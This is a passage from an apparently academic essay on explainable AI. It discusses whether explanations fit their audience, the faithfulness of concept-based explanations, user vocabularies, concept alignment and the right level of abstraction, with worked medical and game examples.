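Piaget also held that the two processes are inseparable. A structure must exist before anything can modify it, and each modified structure is then used to assimilate further things. *Learning, Development and Education*, an account of Piaget's theory, concludes from this that a child can profit from an adult's explanation only if the child's cognitive structure is sufficiently prepared to assimilate it. What someone can learn next depends on the concepts they have now, so learnability belongs with the other readings of "assimilability", even though the word fits it less well.

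### Familiarity, simplicity and plausibility

A concept can be familiar and still mislead. One student Posner and colleagues interviewed, CP, read a derivation showing that two clocks would display different times. She kept her belief in absolute time by comparing the result to potential energy, whose value depends on where one chooses to put zero. The comparison satisfied her, but it treats a physical effect as a convention. Choosing a different zero cannot explain why fast-moving mesons last longer than Newtonian mechanics predicts.

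Explanations of models can fail in the same way. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, cite a finding about decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. People without technical expertise assumed that the top question in the diagram was about the most important feature. But a tree might ask about sex first and then about blood pressure on both branches, with only slightly different thresholds. Blood pressure would then decide almost every prediction. A reader who has seen many such diagrams may feel at ease with this one and still draw the wrong conclusion. The definition of assimilability therefore requires a person to use a concept correctly as well as take it in.

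Simplicity is a property of the concept or explanation, such as having few parts, and does not depend on who reads it. PREDICT combines its contributions by a simple rule, addition, but it adds them on the log-hazard scale, where the hazard is roughly the rate at which people who have not yet had the disease get it. Each year of age raises the hazard by about 7–8%. On the log scale, one year at 8% adds ln 1.08, or about 0.077, and ten years add 0.77. Converting back gives *e*^0.77, or about 2.16, so the hazard more than doubles, ignoring interactions. A reader who knows addition but not logarithms would multiply 8% by ten and expect an 80% rise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about compression with the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

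Plausibility is about being convinced, but people can grasp something they don't believe or like. The doctor who wanted the retina network to give one sign less weight at grade 1 could object only because she understood which sign it was using. Posner and colleagues make the same distinction in physics between an intelligible idea, which a student can represent coherently, and a plausible one, which the student expects to fit with what they already believe. For example, a student can understand Einstein's postulate that light in a vacuum always has the same speed, however its source or the observer moves, and still find it absurd.

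The separation isn't perfect. Posner and colleagues note that the more firmly someone accepts Newtonian mechanics, the harder it is for them to imagine a world where this postulate holds. One of the four readings concerns expectations, and an idea that contradicts them is harder to connect to anything. But someone can connect an idea to their expectations by seeing exactly where the two conflict, as the doctor did, without giving up either. We can check whether they have made this connection by asking what the explanation implies, which is a different question from whether they agree with it.

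The relativity interviews also suggest that assessing concepts one at a time has limits. Each postulate is fairly easy to represent, but the theory requires a student to imagine a world where both are true, and what they imply for space and time. Posner and colleagues warn that both students and teachers can mistake understanding the parts for understanding the whole. An explanation made of assimilable concepts may mislead people in the same way.

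### Appeal without faithfulness

Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, while assimilability is a relation between an explanation and the person who receives it. Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, sort the field's goals by what each one constrains. Faithfulness belongs to the explanation method, complexity mainly to the explanation, and trust to the person. Assimilability doesn't fit any one of these categories, because either a different explanation or a better-informed reader can improve it. Zhang and colleagues also argue that higher goals such as trust and accountability depend on faithfulness. Assimilability does not, since a person can easily take in a false account of a model.

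A convincing explanation can do harm if it misrepresents the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If that explanation is convincing but unfaithful, it may be worse than none. The same paper describes a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct outputs, yet no explanation would reflect what the model did.

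Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, tested how faithful some real explanations are. They studied unsupervised methods, which find concept activation vectors by themselves instead of using labelled examples of "striped". Such a method typically shows the user image patches that illustrate each concept, along with a number for its importance. Kumar and Ahuja check whether someone could recover the model's output from this information. Their measure, SURF, calculates a score for each class *i* as

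*ŷ*ᵢ = Σₖ *α*ᵢₖ *c*ᵢₖ

where *c*ᵢₖ is how strongly the picture shows the *k*th concept for that class and *α*ᵢₖ is the concept's importance. If a picture scores 0.9 on a striped patch with importance 2, and 0.5 on a hoof patch with importance 1, its zebra score is 2.3. SURF then compares these scores with the model's own. One comparison converts both sets of scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with nothing in common.

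The first experiment tested the measures themselves on a network that classifies objects in photographs. It compared a perfect explanation, built from the weights of the network's last layer, with one whose importances were randomized and another whose concepts were randomized too. SURF's probability error rose from 0 for the perfect explanation to 0.862 and then 0.883. An earlier measure trains an additional neural network with about a million parameters. In one version, its reconstruction agreed with the model's top class for only 9% of pictures with the perfect explanation, but 98% with the random one.

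Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven published methods, with five concepts per class. The rank correlation in the table compares the order of all the classes and ignores the size of the scores. The last row shows the random explanation from the earlier test on the same network.

| Method | Same top class as the model | Rank correlation | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.366 | 0.195 |
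| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.149 | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.145 | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.093 | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.068 | 0.878 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.005 | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.932 |
| Random explanation | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.883 |

CRAFT's concepts usually point to the right class, but its probability error is about the same as that of the random explanation. Some of this error could come from scores that are in the right order but too close together, which would make the probabilities too even. That can't be the whole reason, because the rank correlations are also low. Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the error to how most methods find concepts. They look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class, so the concepts work badly on other pictures. This may not matter to a reader who only wants to know why a picture was classed as a zebra, but most of these explanations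 would give a poor answer to someone who wants to know how close it came to being classed as a horse.

The results were also poor on other tasks. When the model predicted attributes of faces, only three of the six methods tested did much better than chance. When it estimated people's ages, SAE's reconstruction differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

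Kumar and Ahuja conclude that many "visually compelling" methods are unfaithful. Their experiments support "unfaithful", but they did not measure how compelling anyone found the explanations. There is some separate evidence on this for ICE, whose developers had shown that its concepts were easier to interpret than those from two older techniques. ICE's probability error was 0.628. SURF does assume an explainee, because Kumar and Ahuja chose a weighted sum on the grounds that they think the measure should reflect the mental calculation a reader has to make. But it assumes the same imaginary reader in every case, so the scores can't show which real people would manage the calculation.

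### Whether fit to the audience is part of explanation

If a reader can't use a faithful explanation, one can call it a bad explanation or say it isn't an explanation at all. Philosophers of science have had a similar debate for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, most of the discussion has assumed that scientific explanation has a single form and that a theory should describe its structure. Carl Hempel, who developed the best-known theory of this kind, compared explanation to mathematical proof, which is valid or invalid regardless of who reads it.

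Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, opens with a story about a tower and its shadow. The owner explains the length of the shadow by the height of the tower and the position of the sun. Later, a member of the household reveals that the owner built the tower to that height so that its shadow would reach the terrace. The geometry is the same in both accounts, but the second uses the shadow to explain the tower. Van Fraassen concludes that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the question depends on the context.

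AcaWiki's *The pragmatic theory of explanation* summarizes a why-question as having a topic, a set of alternatives that the questioner has in mind, and a standard for what counts as relevant. Someone may ask why a network labelled a picture "zebra" rather than "horse", and the answer may be the stripes. If they ask why the same network labelled the same picture "zebra" rather than "tiger", the stripes don't help, and the answer may be the hooves.

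The main objection, from Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon, is that this allows too much. If context can make anything relevant, almost any truth can explain almost any other, and a believer in astrology could accept a patient's star sign as the explanation of a scan. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context. One possible reply is that context determines which question someone is asking, while the facts still determine which answers are true. This reply works for the zebra, because whether the network responded to hooves does not depend on who asks.

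Sokol and Flach define explainability as reasoning about transparent information in light of background knowledge, with understanding as the result, so their definition includes the audience. A small decision tree is explainable to someone who can follow its branches and knows what its features mean, but not to someone who lacks that knowledge, even though the tree is equally transparent to both. Their best argument is that "explain" describes an achievement. If an engineer reads a list of clinical signs and understands no more than before, it seems odd to say that anyone has explained the network to them. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had already called the audience the cornerstone of explainable AI, because understandability depends on both the model and the human.

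Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend an objective account of explanation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms of neural networks. They argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour in the computations it performs on its internal representations. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. A valid explanation must be about the model itself, refer to real entities in it, trace a chain of causes and make testable predictions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) repeats these four conditions, none of which concerns the audience. The best argument for this account is that it distinguishes an explanation from a story that only makes people feel they understand. Two networks can produce the same outputs through different computations, and an explanation that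 describes the wrong computations is wrong even if every reader finds it illuminating.

However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the *best* explanation depends on the explainee's concepts and prior beliefs, what kinds of explanation they find easy, and what they want to do with it. They rule out the zip file by describing explanations as compressions that help people to understand. They also need the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms in networks that generalize. Their objective account therefore still depends on people, though on humans in general rather than a particular doctor or engineer.

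Whichever side is right about the word "explanation", it is useful to keep fit to the audience separate from faithfulness, because problems with each need different remedies. If an account of the retina network is unfaithful, someone has to analyse the network again. If it is faithful but the engineer can't follow it, someone has to translate it or teach the engineer, and analysing the network further won't help. Both sides would have to find out what the engineer can take in, but they disagree about what a developer can claim before finding that out. On the objective view, a faithfulness test without human readers can be enough to show that a method explains a model. On Sokol and Flach's view it can't, and the experiments on EiX-GNN would not show whether that method explains anything to anyone.

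## Whether the explainee has the concepts

The simplest model of an explainee is a list of the concepts that person already understands. Coste-Marquis and Marquis, in *From Explanations to Intelligible Explanations*, call this list the user vocabulary, *U*. They represent explanations as logical formulas, so they can prove what a person gains and loses when an explainer restates one in terms of *U*.

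### A diagnosis in the patient's own terms

Their example is a patient, Abraham, who sees distant objects as a blur and thinks he is short-sighted. His ophthalmologist examines him and suspects Marfan syndrome, a name he has never heard. The doctor's knowledge, which Coste-Marquis and Marquis call the domain theory *T*, consists of two rules:

*ms* ⇒ (*bv* ∧ *ss* ∧ *he*)

*my* ⇒ (*bv* ∧ ¬*he*)

Here *ms* stands for Marfan syndrome, *my* for myopia, *bv* for blurred vision, *he* for a hereditary disease and *ss* for the thumb sign. A patient has the thumb sign if the whole end segment of the thumb sticks out beyond the edge of the hand when they fold the thumb across the palm and close the fingers over it. Under the first rule, anyone with Marfan syndrome has blurred vision, the thumb sign and a hereditary disease. Under the second, anyone with myopia has blurred vision and no hereditary disease.

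An assumption explains a symptom if it is consistent with *T* and, together with *T*, implies the symptom. Marfan syndrome and myopia both explain blurred vision. The doctor prefers Marfan syndrome because it also explains the thumb sign, which she has observed.

Abraham's vocabulary is *U* = {*my*, *bv*, *he*}. The projection of an explanation *γ* onto *U* is the set of everything that follows from *T* and *γ* and that uses only terms from *U*:

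Π({*γ*}, *T*, *U*) = {*φ* : *T* ∧ *γ* ⊨ *φ*, and *φ* uses only terms from *U*}

If *γ* is *ms*, the first rule gives blurred vision, the thumb sign and a hereditary disease. The projection omits the thumb sign because Abraham doesn't know the term. By the second rule, someone with a hereditary disease can't have myopia. The projection is therefore equivalent to *bv* ∧ ¬*my* ∧ *he*, or "blurred vision, not myopia, hereditary".

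A program can calculate this by "forgetting" each term outside *U*. To forget a term *x*, it joins two copies of the formula with "or", one with *x* set to false and one with *x* set to true. When it forgets *ms*, the copy with *ms* set to false contradicts the diagnosis, so only the other copy remains. Forgetting *ss* works the same way and leaves the three facts that Abraham can understand.

He now knows that his children might be at risk, which he particularly wanted to find out. However, a projection is only as accurate as the domain theory. Real people with Marfan syndrome are often short-sighted, so a doctor who applied these simplified rules to a patient could tell them something clear but false.

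### Why the doctor shouldn't remove the unknown terms first

Deleting the terms Abraham doesn't know before looking for an explanation gives the wrong answer. If the doctor projects *T* itself onto his vocabulary, only *my* ⇒ (*bv* ∧ ¬*he*) remains, and the only explanation for his blurred vision is myopia. She gets the same answer if she keeps all of *T* but considers only diagnoses whose names he knows. Abraham would get glasses and believe he has no hereditary disease. He knows every word in both the right and wrong answers, so checking the vocabulary of the finished explanation would not reveal the mistake.

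Projection loses information even when it's done in the right order. Abraham can't work out from the three facts that he has Marfan syndrome. They also no longer explain his symptom, because neither "hereditary" nor "not myopia" implies blurred vision in *T*. Blurred vision is in the projection only because it follows from Marfan syndrome, which the projection doesn't mention.

Coste-Marquis and Marquis prove that the projection lets Abraham reach every conclusion in his own terms that he could reach if he knew all of *T*. The proof assumes that he has no false beliefs and draws every logical consequence of what he hears. They also suggest leaving out whatever the user's existing knowledge makes redundant. If Abraham knew the rule about myopia, the doctor could omit "not myopia", because it follows from "hereditary". But he arrived convinced that he was short-sighted, and he might not make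 the inference.

Some unfamiliar terms can be replaced without loss. Abraham asks why the doctor has ruled out myopia, and she mentions the thumb sign, which means nothing to him. Suppose *T* also includes the rule that someone has the thumb sign exactly when their thumb is hypermobile and longer than usual. If Abraham understands those two ideas, the doctor can use them instead. In general, *γ* is definable in *U* if *T* ⊨ *γ* ⇔ Φ for some formula Φ that uses only terms from *U*. Counting unknown words would therefore overstate Abraham's difficulty with the thumb sign, although a definition can be far longer than the term it replaces. Marfan syndrome is not definable in this way, because the rule for it is only a one-way implication.

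### Concepts that users supply

An analyst's list of CAVs may leave out the concept that matters most, just as a list of the diagnoses Abraham knows leaves out Marfan syndrome. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) also restricts explanations to concepts from a user's list, but its method can detect when the list is too short.

One system explains the choices of agents that play video games. The user sees the agent's plan and proposes an alternative, and the system explains why the alternative is worse. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the agent jumps over a skull on its way to a key. If the user asks why it doesn't walk left, the system explains that the agent can walk left only when there is no skull on the left. If the user suggests attacking the skull, the system explains that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan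 costs 20.

Each concept is a classifier that decides whether, say, "skull on the left" applies to a given state of the game. A concept *c* explains why an action *a* fails in a state *s* if the action requires *c* and *c* does not hold in *s*:

*c* ∈ prec(*a*) \ *C*(*s*)

Here prec(*a*) is the set of the action's preconditions and *C*(*s*) is the set of concepts that hold in *s*. The agent's model may be a simulator or a neural network that doesn't list preconditions, so the program finds them by elimination. It starts with the user's concepts that are absent from the state where the action failed. It then samples similar states where the action works and crosses out any concept that is absent from any of them. If no concepts are left, the vocabulary is insufficient.

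One test game is a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in which the player has to turn on a switch before a box will move. Suppose a push fails when the switch is off and there is no wall on the left. "Switch on" and "wall on the left" are both candidates for the missing precondition until the program finds a successful push without a wall on the left, which rules out the wall. If the user never listed the switch, no candidates remain, and the program reports that the list is incomplete. But if every successful push in the sample happens to have a wall on the left, the wrong concept survives, as myopia did. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate a probability for each candidate. The program found the right precondition in all their tests, though in one *Montezuma's Revenge* case its probability was only 0.51, because the concept was so common that its presence in successful states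 was weak evidence.

Thirteen graduate students played two versions of Sokoban and listed the concepts they thought relevant. The researchers discarded two concepts from each list because they couldn't understand them, which left 25 for one version and 38 for the other. Other students then judged the explanations, and 19 out of 20 preferred hearing the missing precondition to being told only which action had failed. For explanations about cost, the number who preferred the concepts is 16 out of 20 in the paper's main table but 14 in its appendix. Only the higher figure would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

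In another test, 48 students played the switch puzzle themselves and saw an explanation whenever they tried something impossible. Those who read the missing precondition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who saw a saliency map. Familiar concepts may not account for all of this difference, because naming the switch reveals more than highlighting a region of the screen. Both groups had studied five concepts and taken a quiz on them before playing, so the experiment provides little evidence of how someone without those concepts would have done.

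When the program reports an incomplete list, asking the user for more concepts may produce irrelevant ones. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) suggests showing the user two states, one where the action fails and one where it works, and asking for a concept present only in the second. This could help someone who knows about switches but forgot to list them. Someone who lacks the concept would have to learn it, and the same work identifies no sufficiently general method for teaching new concepts. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) uses the term "vocabulary reconciliation" for adding concepts to the system, teaching them to the person, and correcting concepts that the two apply differently. Such differences are easy to miss because the word is in both vocabularies.

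### Whether a network's variable deserves its name

Coste-Marquis and Marquis can assume that *he* means the same to the doctor and the patient. In a neural network, someone has to attach names to numerical variables. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, propose conditions under which a person can safely give such a variable the name of a concept. They imagine a person with a set of knobs that each change one property of an object in a picture, such as its size or colour. The person turns a knob and sees which variables change.

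Let *G*ᵢ be the property that the *i*th knob controls. The network's variables are aligned with the person's concepts if each variable *M*ⱼ that appears in explanations has the form

*M*ⱼ = *μ*ⱼ(*G*ᵢ, *N*ⱼ), with *i* = π(*j*)

where π assigns one property to each variable, *μ*ⱼ is a function and *N*ⱼ is random noise. As long as *G*ᵢ stays fixed, turning the other knobs must leave *M*ⱼ unchanged. As *G*ᵢ increases, the average value of *M*ⱼ must move in only one direction. Every concept the person needs must also have at least one variable.

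Suppose size runs from 1 to 10. A variable equal to 3 × size + 1 is aligned with size, even though it is on a different scale. A variable equal to size + redness is not, because it also changes with colour. A variable equal to (size − 5)² depends only on size, but it equals 4 for both size 3 and size 7, so a person who sees a 4 can't tell whether the object is small or large.

Even when each variable in a network matches one of a person's concepts, the person can be wrong about how the variables affect each other. Someone who knows that heating metal changes its colour will expect a change in the network's temperature variable to affect its colour variable. If the network has no such connection, this expectation is wrong.

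A variable can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which is known as concept leakage. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, researchers train some variables to represent the shape and size of a white object on a black background, using pictures in which the object is always in the centre. They then place objects near the top-right or bottom-left corner, and train a second model to predict the corner from the shape and size variables alone. If the second model does better than guessing, the variables must contain information about position.

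Leakage is the improvement in prediction that these variables make possible:

Λ = max 𝔼[ln *q*(*Y* | *M*)] − max 𝔼[ln *r*(*Y*)]

*Y* is the correct corner, *q* is a predictor that sees the variables *M*, and *r* is a predictor that doesn't. Each maximum is taken over all predictors of that kind. If both corners are equally common, the best *r* gives each a probability of 0.5, so its score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If the best *q* always gives the correct corner a probability of 0.8, its score is ln 0.8, or about −0.22, so Λ is 0.47. Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned variables have no leakage.

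They warn that the usual check, which compares a learned concept with human annotations, is not enough to detect leakage. For example, a variable named "red" might also respond to a few blue objects. If the network used that variable to label a blue object, the explanation "because it was red" would correctly identify the variable, but a reader would misunderstand it because they know what "red" means.

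A reader whose concepts align perfectly with the network's may still fail to understand an explanation because they are distracted or overloaded. Perfect alignment isn't always necessary, either. People often communicate successfully despite small differences in meaning, and someone who only reads explanations about ripe apples may need to agree with the network about "red" but not about "blue". Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that no existing measure of alignment suits concepts that influence each other, as temperature and colour do.

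### Reasoning with the translated concepts

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, include the user's reasoning in their definition. They call a model *m* interpretable to a user if two procedures always give the same answer. In one, the model produces an output and someone translates it into the user's terms. In the other, someone translates the input and the user works out the answer:

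τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*)) for every input *x*

Here τ is the translation and *h* is the user's inference. Suppose a model receives two numbers that describe a picture of a digit, which is always 0 or 1. For one picture, both numbers are 0 and the model outputs 1. If τ translates the input as "not a one, not red" and the output as "even", the user can infer from the translated input that the digit is even, which matches the translated output. If the user's inference matches the translated output for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable.

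Nobody can check every possible picture. Even 100 black-or-white pixels have about 10³⁰ combinations (Barbiero and colleagues say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it is far smaller). They check combinations of concepts instead. This works if no pixel gives further information about the output once someone knows the concepts, that is, if *I*(*Y*; *X*ⱼ | *C*₁, …, *C*ₖ) = 0. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations.

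The translation must also preserve concepts. In their account, a concept consists of some sentences together with exactly the objects that satisfy them. Translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" preserves the concept because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it into "unum" ("one") does not.

Even a translation that meets this requirement can hide a mislabelled concept. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model that uses the label "unum" for zeros and "nulla", or "none", for ones. If τ translates "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one", the equation holds. But a reader of Latin who sees "unum" will think the picture shows a one. The equation can show that a suitable translation exists, but not that the explainee uses it.

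It is also unclear what *h* should be for a real person. If *h* is the user's own judgement, the retina network would fail the test with the doctor who understood its use of one sign at grade 1 but objected to it. If *h* is the user's prediction of what the model will do, the network could pass with her. Interpretability would then be close to simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs.

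### Sharing a word without sharing a concept

A user vocabulary is a set, so each concept is either in it or not. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) show that an explainer now needs little besides a list of words. They put each word into captions and pass these through CLIP, a model that represents text and pictures in a shared space, to get a direction for each concept without any example photographs. They then look for minimal sets of concepts that are still sufficient for a prediction after they erase the rest of the list from the network's activations. For one picture of a ship, "harbour" was sufficient. An explainer could easily prepare a different list for each reader, but the meaning of "harbour" would come from CLIP's training data, and the reader might use the word differently.

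People certainly differ in this way. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time. A statistical model that allowed for this inconsistency grouped people with similar patterns of answers, and the results suggested at least ten to thirty versions of the concept behind even a common noun. The probability that two random people shared a version was about 14–70% for the animals and 13–33% for the politicians. Participants were mostly unaware of these differences, and typically expected about two thirds of people to agree with them, however many actually did.

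The paper also reports an average agreement of 50% between people, with a low of 33% for one word. Ordinary pairwise agreement can't average much below 50% on questions with two options, so these figures must measure something else, and the groupings are better evidence. But the groupings don't show that people would disagree about which birds are finches, because two people who can both identify a finch may still differ over what it resembles. That difference could matter if an explanation requires someone to generalize from finches to other animals, but not if it only requires them to recognize a finch.

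In medicine, familiar words can cause serious misunderstandings. Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, surveyed 215 adults without medical training at the Minnesota State Fair. Nearly all (96%) knew that a negative cancer screening was good news, but only 21% knew that an "impressive" X-ray was generally bad news. Just 2% understood "occult infection", which means a hidden infection, and more thought it had something to do with a curse. *The TouCAN Codebook*, a scheme for classifying misunderstandings between doctors and patients, separates everyday words with a special medical meaning from technical terms that patients don't know.

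These people would probably have said they knew the word "impressive", so an explainer who asked them would have added it to *U*. Self-reports are also unreliable for more medical words. According to *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents’ Use of Jargon*, patients who say they are familiar with terms such as "fracture" and "benign" often understand them only partly.

According to Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, someone who has learned a concept can decide fairly competently what it applies to and can perform certain tasks with it. Both abilities come in degrees. For example, a child may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones. Similarly, a patient might recognize the thumb sign in a photograph without knowing that it is evidence for Marfan syndrome. An explainer could test the two abilities separately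 and score each, instead of recording a single yes or no.

### Concepts that people and networks don't share

Freiesleben applies a similar standard to networks. A part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or changing it also removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. A network may have no part that meets this standard for a concept the user knows well.

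He points to network dissection, which compares the region of a picture where a unit is active with the region that people have labelled as, say, an airplane. Its developers counted a match if the overlap was at least 4% of the combined area, and even their best examples reached only about 30%. In the network with the most matches, only about a quarter of the human concepts matched any unit. In a follow-up study, removing units reduced the network's performance on the relevant class by only about 8% on average. These studies, from 2017 and 2018, concern single units, so they don't rule out that a network represents a concept across a whole layer, as the CAV method assumes.

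Networks also use features for which people have no concept. A network may classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon after researchers add noise that people can't see. Freiesleben cites work suggesting that such errors often come from patterns that help predict the class in ordinary pictures, such as a texture typical of sweaters. He concludes that networks learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that the useful concepts people don't use probably far outnumber the ones they do. CAVs can't find these concepts, because an analyst would first have to collect examples of a concept that nobody has.

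If a network recognizes sweaters by such a texture, an explainer can't make the explanation intelligible by choosing better words from the user's vocabulary. The explainer could still project the explanation onto that vocabulary by stating one of its consequences, for instance that the network will recognize the sweater even if someone covers its sleeves and collar. Like Abraham, the user would then know something true about how the network behaves but have no concept of the cause.

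## How detailed the concepts are and how many there are

People who understand every concept in an explanation may still find it too detailed or too vague. Philosophers of science call choosing the level of detail the variables problem, and their standard example is a pigeon trained to peck at red things. The pigeon sees a scarlet card and pecks. One can say it pecked because the card was scarlet, or because the card was red. If tickling or food would also have made it peck, one can say it pecked because it encountered something stimulating. All three explanations are true, but most people prefer "red".

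### Scarlet, red or stimulating

"Red" covers more cases of pecking than "scarlet", but generality alone can't justify preferring it, because "something stimulating" covers still more. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, starts from the idea that an explanation should identify changes that would have prevented the outcome. By this standard, moving from "scarlet" to "red" adds information without losing any. A reader told "scarlet rather than cyan" learns that a cyan card would have prevented the pecking. A reader told "red rather than some other colour" learns this and also that a green card would have prevented it but a crimson one would not.

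The explanation "something stimulating" does lose information. The reader learns that the pigeon would have stayed still if all three stimuli had been absent, but not that a different card would have been enough to keep it still, because someone might also have been tickling it. The reader may also conclude that stopping the tickling could have kept the pigeon still, when nobody was tickling it. The right level of detail depends on the question, and Blanchard adds that the list of all three stimuli would be a perfectly good answer to the general question of why pigeons peck.

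Woodward's *Explanatory autonomy* (2018) gives a more permissive answer. A chart showing whether the pigeon pecks at each shade would describe how pecking depends on colour just as fully as "red" does, so "red" is more economical but no more informative. Woodward allows the coarser concept when the finer details are conditionally irrelevant, meaning that changing them while keeping the coarser variable fixed makes no difference to the outcome. Among red cards, the exact shade makes no difference to whether the pigeon pecks. Similarly, once a gas's temperature and a few other large-scale properties are fixed, the positions of its molecules make almost no difference to its large-scale behaviour.

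Whether the shade is irrelevant depends on the pigeon and the outcome being explained, not on the reader. If the pigeon pecked harder at scarlet than at crimson, "red" would explain whether it pecks but not how hard. People's limitations still matter, because Woodward compares only explanations that someone can actually produce. Even if fundamental physics determines share prices, nobody can derive them from it, so there is no physical explanation to compare with an economic one.

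### The shortest test for a concept

Explanations of image networks can also be too specific or too general. If a network recognizes coffee in pictures of both dark and light brown drinks, the concept "dark brown" is too specific, while "rounded shapes" may be too general even if it fits every picture. In *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, Lemeire and Buijsman (2025) look for a formal rule for choosing the right level of abstraction.

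The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A string of 1,000 binary digits that repeats "0001" has a low complexity, because a short program can print "0001" 250 times. A typical random string of the same length has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, because the program has to contain the whole string. For a concept, *K* is the length of the shortest program that can determine whether the concept applies to any given object.

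Suppose a pigeon pecks only at red and yellow cards. One could invent the concept "redow", meaning red or yellow, and explain that the pigeon pecked at a card because it was redow. Blanchard's account favours this explanation, because swapping a red card for a yellow one would not have prevented the pecking. Lemeire and Buijsman think it is clearly worse than naming the two colours. But if the pigeon pecks at all bright colours, "bright" seems better than a list of bright red, bright orange and bright yellow, even though it also covers several colours.

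They distinguish the two cases by asking whether a concept splits into parts at no extra cost. A set *S* is decomposable if it is the union of two different, non-empty sets *S*₁ and *S*₂ for which

*K*(*S*) = *K*(*S*₁) + *K*(*S*₂ | *S*₁)

where the last term is the length of the extra program needed for *S*₂ once the program for *S*₁ is available, and the equation has to hold only up to a constant. With some invented program lengths, a test for red might take 20 bits, and a test for yellow might take 12 more because it can reuse part of the test for red. The shortest test for redow has to check both, so it takes 32 bits. That equals 20 + 12, and redow is decomposable.

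Testing for brightness takes only one comparison, because a standard way of coding colours has a single number for brightness. Suppose this test takes 15 bits. Splitting "bright" into "bright red" and "bright but not red" adds the 20-bit test for red, so "bright red" alone takes 35 bits, and the total is well over 15. "Bright" is therefore undecomposable, which Lemeire and Buijsman call uniform. The best explanation of an output covers the largest uniform set that contains the input and always leads to that output. For a red card, that set is "red", whether the pigeon also pecks at yellow cards or only at red ones.

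This rule gives short, unified explanations but can leave out what Blanchard cares about. For example, someone who wants to stop the pigeon from pecking and is told only "because the card was red" might replace the card with a yellow one.

No program can calculate *K* for every concept, so Lemeire and Buijsman use it to compare particular tests rather than search for the shortest possible one. *K* also depends on the programming language. A program written in one language can run in another with the help of a translator of fixed length, so changing the language changes *K* by at most that length. This hardly matters for a string of a million digits, but a test for red is short, and the translator's length could easily exceed the difference that determines whether redow is decomposable.

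Their measure does not include the reader, but it depends on a choice of language, which could reflect the reader's concepts. In a language with a built-in instruction for "red or yellow", redow would be uniform. A driver who treats red and yellow traffic lights alike as a reason to stop has something like this instruction. One could extend the definition by treating everything in the user vocabulary as built in, and the best level would then differ between readers. Lemeire and Buijsman don't take this step, though they make a related point about the pigeon. If researchers could measure its brain and found that colour, food and tickling all produced the same signal, "something stimulating" would become a uniform concept.

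### How much complexity a reader tolerates

Porcedda (2023), in *Interpretability Is Not Explainability*, includes the reader explicitly. The paper is about a system that recommends online teaching materials, and its explanations include rules of the form "if A and B, then C". A rule with *n* conditions on *s* different features has complexity

*ω* = (*n*/*s*)(*n* − 1)

so a rule with one condition has a complexity of 0. Understandability then falls as *ω* grows relative to *ω*_b, the complexity that the user can tolerate:

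*U* = exp(−(*ω* / 3*ω*_b)²)

Porcedda proposes a similar curve, 1 − tanh²(*ω* / 3*ω*_b). Both curves start at 1 for the simplest rule, are close to 0.9 when *ω* equals *ω*_b, and approach 0 for very complex rules.

One of the paper's examples is a rule for recognizing a species of iris. It gives a range for each of four measurements, such as a petal length between 1.4 and 1.5. With four conditions on four features, *ω* is 3. Suppose a novice tolerates a complexity of 1 and an expert tolerates 3. The first formula gives exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 for the novice and exp(−1/9) ≈ 0.89 for the expert.

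These results depend on the rule's wording. Writing "between 1.4 and 1.5" as "at least 1.4 and at most 1.5" gives eight conditions on the same four features and raises *ω* to 14.

| Rule | Reader | First formula | Second formula |
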